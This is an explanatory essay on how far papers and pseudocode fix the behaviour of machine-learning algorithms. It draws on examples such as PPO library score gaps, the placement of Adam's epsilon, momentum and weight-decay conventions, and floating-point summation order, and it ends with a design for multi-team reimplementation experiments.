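# Does a description fix what an algorithm does? Independent reimplementation in machine learning

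## What does it mean for a description to fix an algorithm's behaviour?

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. Researchers usually publish a new method as a paper that describes it in prose, equations and pseudocode (an informal outline of a program for human readers). Others then write code from the paper to check the result, compare the method with their own, or use it. Independent reimplementation means writing this code from the paper alone, without looking at the original code. It tests the description as well as the result. If competent people follow the same text and their programs behave differently, the text did not determine the behaviour.

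Implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared several programs for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular method for teaching software to play games and control robots. They gave the programs the same settings and trained each one five times on the Atari game Atlantis. Baselines, the OpenAI library that holds the original PPO program, reached an average score of 2,088,141, while Stable Baselines3, a later library, reached 881,192. The difference came from a time limit that isn't part of PPO's equations. Stable Baselines3 ended every game after 108,000 screen frames, about half an hour of play, while Baselines let games run longer. When Hundal and colleagues set the same limit in Baselines, its average fell to 848,218.

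Some vocabulary is needed to say what went wrong there. A machine-learning model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A learning rule is a formula for changing them, and training applies the rule again and again, each time to another batch of data. The simplest learning rule is gradient descent:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and L(θ) for the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on the current batch. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves θ a step in the opposite direction. The step size α is a hyperparameter, a setting that a person chooses and the learning rule does not adjust. Most training is also partly random, because the program uses a random-number generator to set the starting parameters and the order of the data. The generator starts from a number called the random seed, and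 changing the seed makes the same program produce a different model.

PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number called the reward after each action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

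### A specification as a set of programs

A specification is whatever an implementer works from, such as a paper, a formal definition or even another program. Computer scientists often treat a specification as the set of all programs that satisfy it, meaning those that do only what it permits. A University of Washington lecture uses the specification "returns an integer ≥ its argument". A program that returns its argument unchanged satisfies this, as does one that adds seven or a random positive whole number.

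Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, build a mathematical theory of programming on this idea. They use a single concept for specifications and programs, and define correctness by the subset relation. A program is a very narrow specification, and writing code from a paper means choosing a small subset of what the paper allows.

On this view a specification fixes the behaviour if all the programs in its set behave alike. The set can be large, because programs can differ in language, variable names and code layout and still produce the same results. Whether a specification fixes the behaviour depends on how closely those results have to agree.

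### Four levels of sameness

In the strictest sense, a description fixes an algorithm's behaviour if any two programs that follow it produce the same bits from the same data and seed. Papers hardly ever guarantee this. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* that fixing the seed is necessary but not enough, because rounding errors differ between implementations and between kinds of hardware. The order of additions can also change the result, and a summation sign in an equation does not specify that order. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first.

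A more reasonable standard is the same update up to rounding. Two programs meet it if, starting from identical parameters, data and random draws, they apply their learning rules once and no parameter differs by more than a small tolerance. A precise equation can fix the update to this degree. A shared seed does not guarantee identical random draws, however. If one program shuffles the data before it draws the starting parameters and the other does so afterwards, the same seed gives them different shuffles and starting parameters.

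Two programs can fail this test and still produce the same distribution of results over many seeds, even if no single run matches. Hundal and colleagues found a possible case. The libraries in their study used different functions for gradient clipping, which shrinks very large gradients before each step. When they turned clipping off everywhere, the gaps in score remained, so clipping had not caused them. This is weaker than showing that the two functions are equivalent, which would take a direct swap. Conversely, two programs with the same learning rule are guaranteed to agree on results only if everything around the rule also matches. The Atlantis result shows that they could apply an identical update and still end with different scores, because the length of a game changes the data that the rule receives.

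The loosest requirement is to reach the same conclusion, usually about which method performs best. Scores can differ a good deal while the ranking stays the same. Hundal and colleagues used a different implementation to repeat a published comparison of settings for another reinforcement-learning method, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient. The best batch size was again 128, but the original study's best network size now only tied with a smaller one. A conclusion can also be unreliable even if the program prints identical numbers every time. In *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) argue that people can build unreproducible findings on perfectly reproducible methods; a ranking that depends on one lucky seed would be an example.

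So a description may fix the conclusion without fixing the scores, or the update without fixing the bits. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) similarly distinguishes technical, statistical and conceptual replicability, but it has no separate category for the update, which is what an equation describes most directly.

### Whether two programs are the same algorithm

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that there is no exact general answer to whether two programs implement the same algorithm. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore, who had asked for a precise definition under which programs in different languages could implement the same algorithm, and programs that compute the same function could implement different ones.

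One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder. From 48 and 18 it goes to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and stops at 6. Euclid's own version is closer to repeated subtraction, which takes 18 from 48 twice to reach 12 and continues from there. Subtracting takes more steps, but a child who cannot yet divide could do it. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm.

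Whether a difference between two programs counts as a detail also depends on the purpose of the comparison. For example, a program that applies one function to the output of another can store the whole intermediate output, which saves time, or recompute each character whenever it needs one, which saves memory. A programmer with plenty of time and memory could call this difference a detail, but it would matter to a programmer short of memory.

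Blass and colleagues also doubt that "the same algorithm" is a consistent relation. Quicksort orders a list by choosing one element, the pivot, and separating the smaller elements from the larger. Some versions use the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five instead of three seems like a trivial change, as does using seven instead of five. But if the number keeps growing until the median covers the whole list, choosing the pivot is practically as hard as sorting. The first and last versions then seem to be different algorithms, even though each version seems to be the same algorithm as the next.

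These arguments rest on cases, and one could instead stipulate an exact definition. *Algorithms, equivalence of*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, describes equivalence as giving the same results for the same inputs, which would make every correct sorting method one algorithm. Blass and colleagues discuss a much finer relation that requires the same states and the same transition at every step, and it separates the two versions of Euclid's algorithm. Neither definition matches what people usually mean by "the same algorithm". This is less of a problem than it sounds for someone checking a machine-learning paper, who mainly needs to know whether the programs agree at the level that matters for their purpose.

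Blass and colleagues also reject pseudocode as a basis for exact comparison because its meaning is imprecise. The set of programs that fit a paper's description therefore has no exact boundary, and two readers can disagree in good faith about whether a given program belongs to it.

### Gap, bug and chance

Two programs can disagree for three reasons. The specification may have a gap, meaning that it leaves a choice open, states it ambiguously or contradicts itself, and the choice changes what the programs compute. One of the programs may have a bug and do something the specification rules out. Or the difference may be ordinary random variation between seeds.

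Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives a clear example of a description that leaves a choice open. Theorists describe an environment mathematically by its states, actions, starting conditions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and the mathematics does not determine whether losing one life should end an episode, so both choices are legitimate. Two common libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium, leave this option off by default, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 turn it on. Castro found that the choice can have a large effect on scores.

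Bugs can be harder to see when every implementation has the same one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training (2025)* examined five open-source programs that train language models with PPO. All five divided the loss by the length of the response, which the written PPO objective does not do, so each token in a long answer counted for less than one in a short answer. Comparing the programs with one another would not have revealed the discrepancy. Calling it a bug assumes that the written objective is the authority. According to the University of Washington lecture, when a program and a specification disagree, either or both may be wrong.

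Whether Stable Baselines3 departed from the specification on Atlantis depends on what counts as the specification. PPO's learning rule alone doesn't set a frame limit, but if the specification is the original program, Stable Baselines3 departed from it by stopping games early. If a paper contradicts itself, no program satisfies it, so every implementer has to drop one of the conflicting statements, and two implementers may drop different ones.

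Chance is the easiest of the three to check, because it shows up within a single program. Hundal and colleagues calculated how often luck would produce score differences as large as theirs if the three best PPO programs were equally good. For Atlantis, the probability was about one in eight billion. When the programs had the same frame limit, it was about one in eleven, which is too weak to count as evidence of a difference, though five runs per program are too few to rule one out. Using the conventional threshold of one in twenty, they found differences in nine of 56 games, where luck alone would produce about three on average. Weaker cases such as Robotank, at roughly one in fifty, are therefore doubtful, but luck is not a plausible explanation for the original Atlantis result.

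### Rerunning and rebuilding

Most checks on published work rerun the authors' own code. This can show that the code yields the reported numbers, but not that the paper describes the code, because it tests only the one program the authors happened to write. Independent reimplementation tests another program that fits the paper's description.

The terms for this difference are used inconsistently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) now says "reproduced" when a second team uses the original team's materials and "replicated" when it develops its own. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, so the same term can have opposite meanings in older and newer papers. Raff and colleagues follow the newer usage, and describe replication in machine learning as highly understudied, probably because rewriting a method from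 scratch takes so much labour.

Edward Raff argues for that work in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*. A paper is supposed to distil what the researchers learned. If nobody can obtain the result without their code, the paper may have failed to capture whatever produced it. The code may also contain bugs that happen to improve the result, and rerunning it would preserve them. When Raff counted reimplementation attempts, he excluded papers whose released code might have influenced the attempt.

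By that standard, the libraries in the Atlantis comparison are poor evidence about the PPO paper itself, because OpenAI's code was public and later developers could consult it whenever the paper was unclear. People working from the text alone might well have written implementations that differed more.

### When is a description good enough?

No paper fixes every detail of an algorithm. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a practical standard in *IdeaAmbig*, a benchmark of gaps in research descriptions. A description is not ready for implementation if two competent implementers could make materially different choices about the method with no evidence for which one was intended. If evidence elsewhere in the description settles the choice, a reader who overlooked it has not found a gap.

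They do not require a description to fix routine hyperparameters, engineering details or choices that the researchers openly left to the implementer. That is sensible if the aim is to build the intended method, but too lenient if the aim is to obtain the same score. For example, the limit on the length of a game looks like an engineering detail, but changing it more than doubled the result on Atlantis. It is often unclear which details are routine until somebody has varied them.

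### Underspecification in another sense

Machine-learning researchers also use "underspecification" for a problem that a better description would not solve. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on test data resembling the training data. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

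They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model, in which β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as does a transmission rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but in the standard equations the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. The equations are complete, so the ambiguity comes from the data.

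The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with identical pipelines, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. All 50 came from one program, so different readings of a description can't explain the variation. Publishing the full program would let others reproduce this spread but wouldn't narrow it.

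## How much does an equation or pseudocode leave open?

Equations and pseudocode are usually the most exact part of a machine-learning paper. Adam, a standard choice for training language models, is an optimizer, the part of a training program that uses gradients to update the parameters. It is a fair test of how exact such descriptions are, because Kingma and Ba (2014) described it with unusual care. They gave pseudocode for the whole procedure, a default value for each of its four settings and a derivation of its least obvious step.

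### Adam line by line

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same step size. Adam adjusts the step for each parameter according to that parameter's recent gradients. For every parameter it keeps two running averages, m and v, which both start at zero, and it counts the steps with t. At each step it computes the gradient g and then runs five lines:

```
m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
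m̂ ← m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)
v̂ ← v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)
θ ← θ − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

The value m is an average of recent gradients. With the default β₁ of 0.9, the newest gradient counts for a tenth of it. The value v is a similar average of the squared gradients, taken over many more steps because β₂ is 0.999. The next two lines, called bias correction, adjust for m and v starting at zero. After one step m is 0.1g, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 restores g. The last line divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, which is roughly the typical size of the gradient. A parameter whose gradient is always 5 and one whose gradient is always 0.005 therefore both move by about α per step, 0.001 by default. The small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, prevents division by zero.

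An implementer who skipped Adam's bias correction would get a different algorithm. With a constant gradient, the first step would be 3.2 times as long as it should be and the tenth 6.5 times as long. Kingma and Ba found that training without the correction often diverged when β₂ was close to 1. Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, point out that the correction acts much like a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and lasts about a thousand steps at the default β₂.

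Given the parameters and the gradient, these five lines leave very little open about a single update, but in practice the result can still differ when a batch doesn't reach part of the network. The pseudocode still moves the parameters there, even though their gradient is zero, because m holds earlier gradients. A parameter with a nonzero gradient on step one and a zero gradient on step two moves by 0.67α on step two. The optimizers in PyTorch, one of the main neural network libraries, take a step if the gradient is zero but skip the parameter if the gradient is missing, according to the documentation of PyTorch's *SGD*. By default, parameters that the batch did not reach have a missing gradient, so they don't move.

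### Where to add epsilon

The last line becomes ambiguous when someone puts it into words. "We add ε to the denominator for stability" could mean √v̂ + ε, with the constant outside the square root, or √(v̂ + ε), with it inside. On the first step, m̂ is g and v̂ is g². Suppose the gradient is 10⁻⁶ and ε is 10⁻⁸. With ε outside the root, the denominator is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸, and the parameter moves by 0.99 of the learning rate (the step size α). With ε inside, the denominator is √(10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁸), almost exactly 10⁻⁴, and the parameter moves by 0.01 of the learning rate.

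An implementer with Kingma and Ba's pseudocode at hand has no such problem, because it puts ε outside. But the same paper contains another formula. To save computation, Kingma and Ba suggest replacing the last three lines with

θ ← θ − αₜ m / (√v + ε̂), where αₜ = α √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

This version of Adam adds the constant before correcting v for starting at zero. A fixed ε̂ therefore acts like an ε about 32 times as large on the first step and 1.26 times as large on the thousandth. Kingma and Ba mark the difference with a hat on the symbol but give no default for ε̂.

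Both formulas are in use. PyTorch's *Adam* follows the main pseudocode and sets the constant to 10⁻⁸. The *Adam* in Keras, the library usually used with TensorFlow, sets its constant to 10⁻⁷, and the documentation identifies that constant as ε̂. The table gives the length of the first step as a fraction of the learning rate.

| Where the constant goes | Value | Gradient 10⁻⁶ | Gradient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
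| Outside the root (PyTorch default) | 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Inside the root | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Outside, before bias correction | 10⁻⁸ | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Outside, before bias correction (Keras default) | 10⁻⁷ | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that all four versions take the same step with ordinary gradients. They differ only for parameters with very small gradients, so a quick test on a small problem would pass all four, and a mistake here can go unnoticed.

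"Adam with default settings" therefore refers to different algorithms in different libraries. The optimizer library optimi sets ε to 10⁻⁶ and β₂ to 0.99, and its developers maintain that these values usually work better than PyTorch's. Agarwal and colleagues found ε both inside and outside the square root across frameworks and optimizers, with default values that "vary wildly". Their own general pseudocode puts it inside. When they trained a translation model with AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, changing ε altered the training curves dramatically. They changed only the size of ε, not its position, but for small gradients, moving ε inside the root has the same effect as enlarging it to √ε.

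The constant ε can also be large enough to change how the method behaves. Agarwal and colleagues cite a hyperparameter search that selected ε = 9475. At that value the denominator is practically the same for every parameter, so Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Gould and Tanaka (2024) define Adam without ε in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*. This is convenient for their mathematics, but it makes the step 0/0 for a parameter that has never had a nonzero gradient. Agarwal and colleagues, who also recommend trying ε = 0, leave such a parameter unchanged.

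### Momentum and the learning rate

Momentum is older and simpler than Adam. The optimizer keeps a buffer v, a decaying sum of past gradients, and moves the parameters along it, which smooths out the noise between batches. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, usually comes with it. PyTorch computes

v ← μv + g, then θ ← θ − αv

with μ as the momentum setting, often 0.9. Keras' *SGD* stores the learning rate inside the buffer. Up to a change of sign, it computes

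v ← μv + αg, then θ ← θ − v

PyTorch and Keras move the parameters identically as long as the learning rate stays constant. If the gradient is always 1, the momentum coefficient μ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.1, PyTorch's buffer settles at 10 and Keras's at 1, and both take steps of length 1. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, PyTorch multiplies its buffer of 10 by the new rate and moves the parameter by 0.1. Keras computes 0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 and moves it by 0.91, because its buffer still holds gradients scaled by the old rate. The difference fades over the next few dozen steps, but by then Keras has moved the parameter an extra 8.1 units, as far as PyTorch moves in 81 steps at the new rate.

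Learning rates are routinely cut partway through training, so a description such as "SGD with momentum 0.9, learning rate divided by ten halfway" covers two procedures. One multiplies the accumulated momentum by the current learning rate at each step. The other multiplies each gradient by the learning rate before adding it to the momentum. Neither is a bug, but a PyTorch user suspected one in the first procedure, which PyTorch uses, and asked about it in a forum thread, *Learning rate applied twice for momentum when using SGD*. The answer was that the design is intentional and keeps each step proportional to the current learning rate. PyTorch's documentation gives both forms and notes that other frameworks use the second.

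The usual equation also leaves out how the buffer starts. According to the documentation, PyTorch sets it to the first gradient, while some frameworks start it at zero. The difference matters only with dampening, which scales down each gradient before it enters the buffer. PyTorch applies dampening only from the second step, so with dampening of 0.9 and a first gradient of 1, its buffer holds 1 after the first step. A buffer that started at zero would hold 0.1.

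### Weight decay, coupled and decoupled

Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which tends to make the model fit its training data less closely. Coupled weight decay adds λθ to the gradient g, where θ is the parameter and λ sets the strength of the decay, and passes the sum to the optimizer. Decoupled weight decay leaves the gradient unchanged and shrinks the parameter directly. In plain gradient descent with learning rate α, the two give the same update, since θ − α(g + λθ) equals (1 − αλ)θ − αg.

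Coupled and decoupled weight decay are not equivalent in Adam, because Adam divides the coupled decay term by √v̂ along with the gradient. For example, if a parameter equals 1 and its gradient on the first step is zero, with λ = 0.01 and α = 0.001, coupled decay turns the gradient into 0.01. Adam then divides 0.01 by its own size and moves the parameter by the full learning rate, 0.001. Decoupled decay moves it by αλθ, which is 0.00001. If the gradient is 0.5 instead, coupled decay raises it to 0.51, the division cancels the increase, and the first step is the same length as it would be without decay.

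Adam with decoupled weight decay is called AdamW. The weight-decay option in PyTorch's Adam is coupled by default, but setting decoupled_weight_decay turns the optimizer into AdamW. A paper that reports "Adam with weight decay 0.01" may mean either. PyTorch's documentation has also been unclear about which kind of decay its Adam uses. *Update Adam documentation*, a note on a change to PyTorch's code, records that Adam does L2 regularization, another name for coupled decay. But the PyTorch 1.9 documentation described the penalty as following the paper that proposed decoupled decay, which a reader could easily have taken to mean AdamW.

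Decoupled decay is also ambiguous about whether the learning rate multiplies λ. In *Benchopt*, a framework for comparing optimization methods, Moreau, Massias and colleagues (2022) found that PyTorch multiplied the two and TensorFlow did not. With their Adam settings of λ = 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.001, decay under PyTorch's rule removes 0.002% of each parameter per step. TensorFlow's rule would remove 2%, so a parameter with no gradient would lose 87% of its value within a hundred steps. They therefore multiplied the decay by the learning rate by hand in TensorFlow, and had to update it whenever the learning rate changed.

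Current documentation doesn't always make clear whether the learning rate multiplies the weight decay. Keras' AdamW has a default decay of 0.004, but its reference page gives no formula and doesn't state which rule it uses. PyTorch's AdamW has a default of 0.01, according to the copy of its reference pages on Mintlify. optimi offers both rules, and its developers warn that users will probably have to lower the decay if they choose the one without the learning rate.

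### One network in two libraries

An optimizer is a small part of a training program. Moreau and colleagues also tried to train the same network, the image classifier ResNet18, in PyTorch 1.10 and TensorFlow 2.8. They used the official versions of the network where they could and wrote unit tests, small automatic checks of single components, to find where the two disagreed. They found eight differences:

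| Component | PyTorch 1.10 | TensorFlow 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias terms in convolutions | No | Yes |
| Decoupled weight decay | Multiplied by the learning rate | Independent of it |
| Batch-normalisation momentum | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Starting weights, convolutions | Normal distribution, scaled by outputs | Uniform, scaled by the average of inputs and outputs |
| Starting weights, last layer | Uniform, scaled by inputs | Uniform, scaled by the average of inputs and outputs |
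| Starting bias, last layer | Uniform random | Zero |
| Convolutions that skip every other pixel | Start one pixel off | End one pixel off |
| Variance in batch normalisation | One formula in training, another afterwards | The same formula throughout |

Some of these matter less than others. A convolution slides small filters over an image, and its bias is a constant added to the output. ResNet18 follows each convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the batch and so removes the constant. Moreau and colleagues say the choice of which pixels to skip shouldn't affect final accuracy either. They aligned it anyway, because otherwise the two networks gave different outputs for the same image and the unit tests were harder to use.

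The starting weights matter more. For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, the standard formulas behind these two defaults give PyTorch's weights twice the variance of TensorFlow's. Batch normalisation also keeps running averages of the mean and variance, which the network uses after training. Under TensorFlow's definition of momentum, a value of 0.99 leaves 37% of the starting value in those averages after a hundred batches, while 0.9 leaves almost nothing. PyTorch defines momentum the opposite way, so 0.9 in TensorFlow is 0.1 in PyTorch. An implementer who copies "batch-normalisation momentum 0.9" into PyTorch from a paper that uses TensorFlow's definition gets averages that mostly reflect the latest batch.

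Moreau and colleagues could not reconcile the variance formulas that PyTorch and TensorFlow use in batch normalization. During training, PyTorch uses the plain variance of the batch, but for use after training it stores that variance multiplied by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of values in the estimate. TensorFlow couldn't switch formulas between training and later use. The factor is close to 1 when m is in the thousands but 1.33 when m is 4, so the difference can matter for small batches and in the deeper layers, where each image has shrunk to a few pixels.

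These eight items would not normally be considered part of the definition of ResNet18, and the components they affect have the same or similar names in the different programs. Moreau and colleagues list where the programs differ, but they did not measure how much each difference affects accuracy. For an additional test, they used VGG16, an older image network, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The original VGG16 paper had no experiments on small images and did not specify how to adapt the last layers, so they followed other people's code. Under the definition of independent reimplementation, this counts as consulting other implementers, though it is hard to see what else they could have done.

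### What surrounds the update rule

Kingma and Ba's pseudocode leaves the implementer to choose the starting parameters it takes as input, the "stochastic objective" whose gradient it computes at each step, and the convergence test for its loop, which repeats "while θₜ not converged".

Starting parameters come from an initialisation scheme, and the libraries differ there, as ResNet18 showed. The stochastic objective is usually the loss on a batch, but the pseudocode doesn't specify how to draw the batches. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 make 390 batches of 128 and leave 80 images over, which a program may use as a short batch or drop. The pseudocode also doesn't specify whether to sum or average the loss over the batch. The choice barely affects Adam, because summing over 128 images multiplies both the gradients and √v̂ by 128, and these factors cancel except for the effects of ε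 and coupled weight decay. With SGD, summing makes the step 128 times longer.

The pseudocode gives no test for convergence. In practice, people stop after a fixed number of steps or keep the model that scored best during training. Which model scores best can depend on the data used for scoring. Moreau and colleagues checked whether this mattered for ResNet18 by choosing the model with training images they had set aside, and their comparison of training techniques barely changed.

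Adam's pseudocode keeps the learning rate α constant, but Kingma and Ba divided it by √t in their logistic regression experiments, which matches the assumption in their convergence proof. A schedule like this can matter more than the choice of optimizer. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by "grafting", which takes the length of each step from one optimizer and the direction from another. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large image collection, with every pairing of SGD, Adam and AdaGrad. When AdaGrad set the length, accuracy was about 65%, whichever optimizer chose the direction. When SGD or Adam set it, accuracy was between 72.8% and 75.4%. On a translation task, AdaGrad's step lengths gave the best scores. So if two papers compare "Adam" with "SGD" but use different schedules, they may mostly be comparing the schedules.

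A paper can state a learning-rate schedule in full and still leave open what counts as a step. Keras can add up gradients over several batches before each update, and its schedules then count batches, not updates. With four batches per update, a schedule written for 10,000 steps ends after 2,500 updates.

In a description of gradient clipping, "clipped at 1" could also refer to any of the three kinds that Keras offers. Clipping each value separately turns a gradient of (3, 4) into (1, 1), while clipping its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which keeps the direction. The third kind clips by the combined length of all the gradients in the model.

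Preprocessing happens before the optimizer starts, and it can have a larger effect than anything discussed so far. In the ResNet18 experiments, training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from about 18% to about 8%. Preprocessing also affects logistic regression, a much simpler method. Moreau and colleagues found that rescaling the inputs to a common spread gave about a tenfold speedup on one dataset, among the programs that converged, but slowed some programs down on another.

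They also found that the programs were not all designed to minimise the same function. Logistic regression usually has an intercept, a constant that shifts all predictions, and the penalty on large parameters normally leaves it out. snapML and liblinear penalise it too, so their final losses are not comparable with those of the other packages.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

An equation defines its result over the real numbers, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. In the earlier sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the order of addition changed only the last digit, but it can change the whole answer. The 32-bit format keeps about seven digits. Near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. Therefore (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1.

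On parallel hardware, the programmer often doesn't control the order of addition. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums. For example, the exact sum of 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1 is 2. Adding them from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gives 1. If one thread adds the first two numbers and another the last two, the total is 0. If the threads take alternate numbers, it is 2. The division of work can depend on the processor, the batch size and the library version. If the hardware combines partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, the result can also vary between two runs of the same program on the same machine. Matrix multiplications, batch averages and most other steps in a neural network consist of such sums, so the gradient may already differ before it reaches the optimizer.

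PyTorch has three implementations of the same formula for the Adam optimizer. One loops over the parameter arrays, one handles many arrays at once, and a "fused" one is in theory the fastest. If the user doesn't choose, PyTorch normally uses the many-at-once version when all the parameters are on an Nvidia graphics processor, and the loop otherwise. Moving a program to another machine can therefore change which code computes the update, even if the program is unchanged.

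These differences are usually around one part in ten million for a single 32-bit operation, whereas the two momentum conventions differed by a factor of nine in a single step. But each update affects the next gradient, so in a neural network small differences can grow until two runs end with different parameters, much as if they had started from different seeds.

A description leaves less open when the problem is simpler. Logistic regression and the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, are convex, so they have no false minima for a program to get stuck in. Moreau and colleagues ran two separately written programs for a Lasso method that adjusts one coefficient at a time in a fixed order, and the two made identical progress at every iteration. With no random choices and a single target, the description was enough. Numerical precision still visibly affected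 logistic regression, where two solvers that used 32-bit arithmetic on graphics processors stopped further from the optimum than the others.

Lower precision can make part of a formula ineffective. The smallest positive number in the common 16-bit format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If √v̂ is zero, adding Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸ in this format still gives zero, so the program divides by zero, which ε was meant to prevent. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ also rounds to zero. To address this second problem, Keras has an option that multiplies the loss by a constant before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by the same constant before the update. With a constant of 1,024, the gradient becomes about 10⁻⁵, which the format can hold. In exact arithmetic the two operations cancel, so the written learning rule is the same with or without them.

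## How can independent reimplementation measure ambiguity?

Close reading can reveal ambiguities in a description, as it did with Adam, but it doesn't show how many implementers each one would affect or how much their results would change. Measuring that takes an experiment in which several teams implement the same method from the same text.

### The experiment, step by step

The organiser first freezes the specification, for example one paper with its appendix, and decides whether the implementations must agree on a single update, the distribution of scores or the final conclusion. The organiser then recruits implementers who don't share code or discuss the work with each other. Answering their questions can weaken the test, because every answer adds to the specification. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version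 Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) took questions only by email and, if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, sent the answer to everyone.

Machine-learning teams can also share decisions without communicating. If they all use PyTorch, they inherit the same default weight initialisation and the same ε, so some of their agreement comes from the library. Prescribing one library hides the gaps in the description that its defaults fill, while letting teams choose adds differences between libraries to the spread of results. Either design is reasonable, but the organiser has to state which was used.

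The next step is to hold constant everything the specification fixes, such as the data, the stated hyperparameters and the length of training. This can be a lot of work. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, describes a 46-page document that set the processing sequence and every parameter a user could choose for a comparison of commercial seismic software. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing real numbers, because in an earlier trial different orders of computation had made correct programs look faulty.

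Each program then runs on several seeds to show how much its results vary by chance. If two programs still differ, the usual way to find the source is differential testing, which means running both on the same inputs and tracing the first intermediate value that differs back to a line of code.

Two programs can differ in dozens of lines that have no effect on the score, so finding a line that differs does not show that it caused the spread in scores. The organiser therefore adds the missing detail to the specification, has teams build the method again, and checks whether the spread shrinks. Only this last step shows that a gap in the specification caused the difference. New teams are better for it than the old ones, who already know where the trouble was. Another group of new teams should work from the old text, since the spread could also shrink by luck. A quicker test is to copy the line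 from one program into another, as Hundal and colleagues did with the frame limit on Atlantis. This shows that the line changed the score, but not that an extra sentence in the paper would have made implementers write it.

The organiser also has to check whether the frozen text already specified the point. If it did, the teams that departed from it had a bug, and the new sentence only made that bug less likely.

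### Splitting the spread

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If several teams each run their program on many seeds, the variance of all the scores splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the teams' means + average variance within a team

Results vary partly because the teams' programs differ and partly because each program's results vary with the seed. With only a few seeds, chance also affects each team's average. If the variance within a team is s² and the team ran n seeds, chance alone gives its average a variance of s²/n. The organiser has to subtract that amount from the variance of the averages to estimate how much the differences between programs add.

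Suppose five teams each build a classifier from the same paper and run it with five seeds. Their mean accuracies are 80, 82, 79, 81 and 60, and the standard deviation within every team is 4, so the variance within each team is 16.

| | All five teams | Without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the team averages | 85.3 | 1.7 |
| Part expected from chance (16/5) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Estimated variance between teams | 82.1 | 0 |
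| Variance within a team | 16 | 16 |
| Share of the total that lies between teams | 84% | 0% |

Without the fifth team, the subtraction gives −1.5, which means the remaining teams differ less than we would expect from chance alone. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate is zero.

The whole result therefore depends on the team that scored 60, and the scores alone don't show whether that team had a bug or interpreted the paper in another legitimate way. It may have mixed up the labels of two classes. Or the paper may not have specified whether to sum or average the loss over a batch, in which case a team that summed would have taken much larger steps than teams that averaged, while still following the text. The only way to find out is to compare the team's code with the paper.

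Five teams is also a small sample. The standard 95% interval for the 84% runs from about 57% to 98%, and it is reliable only if team means follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when one team is twenty points below the others. Running a hundred seeds per team instead of five would raise the lower end only to about 65% if the variances stayed the same, so any extra money would be better spent on more teams.

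### Disagreement on the same mathematics

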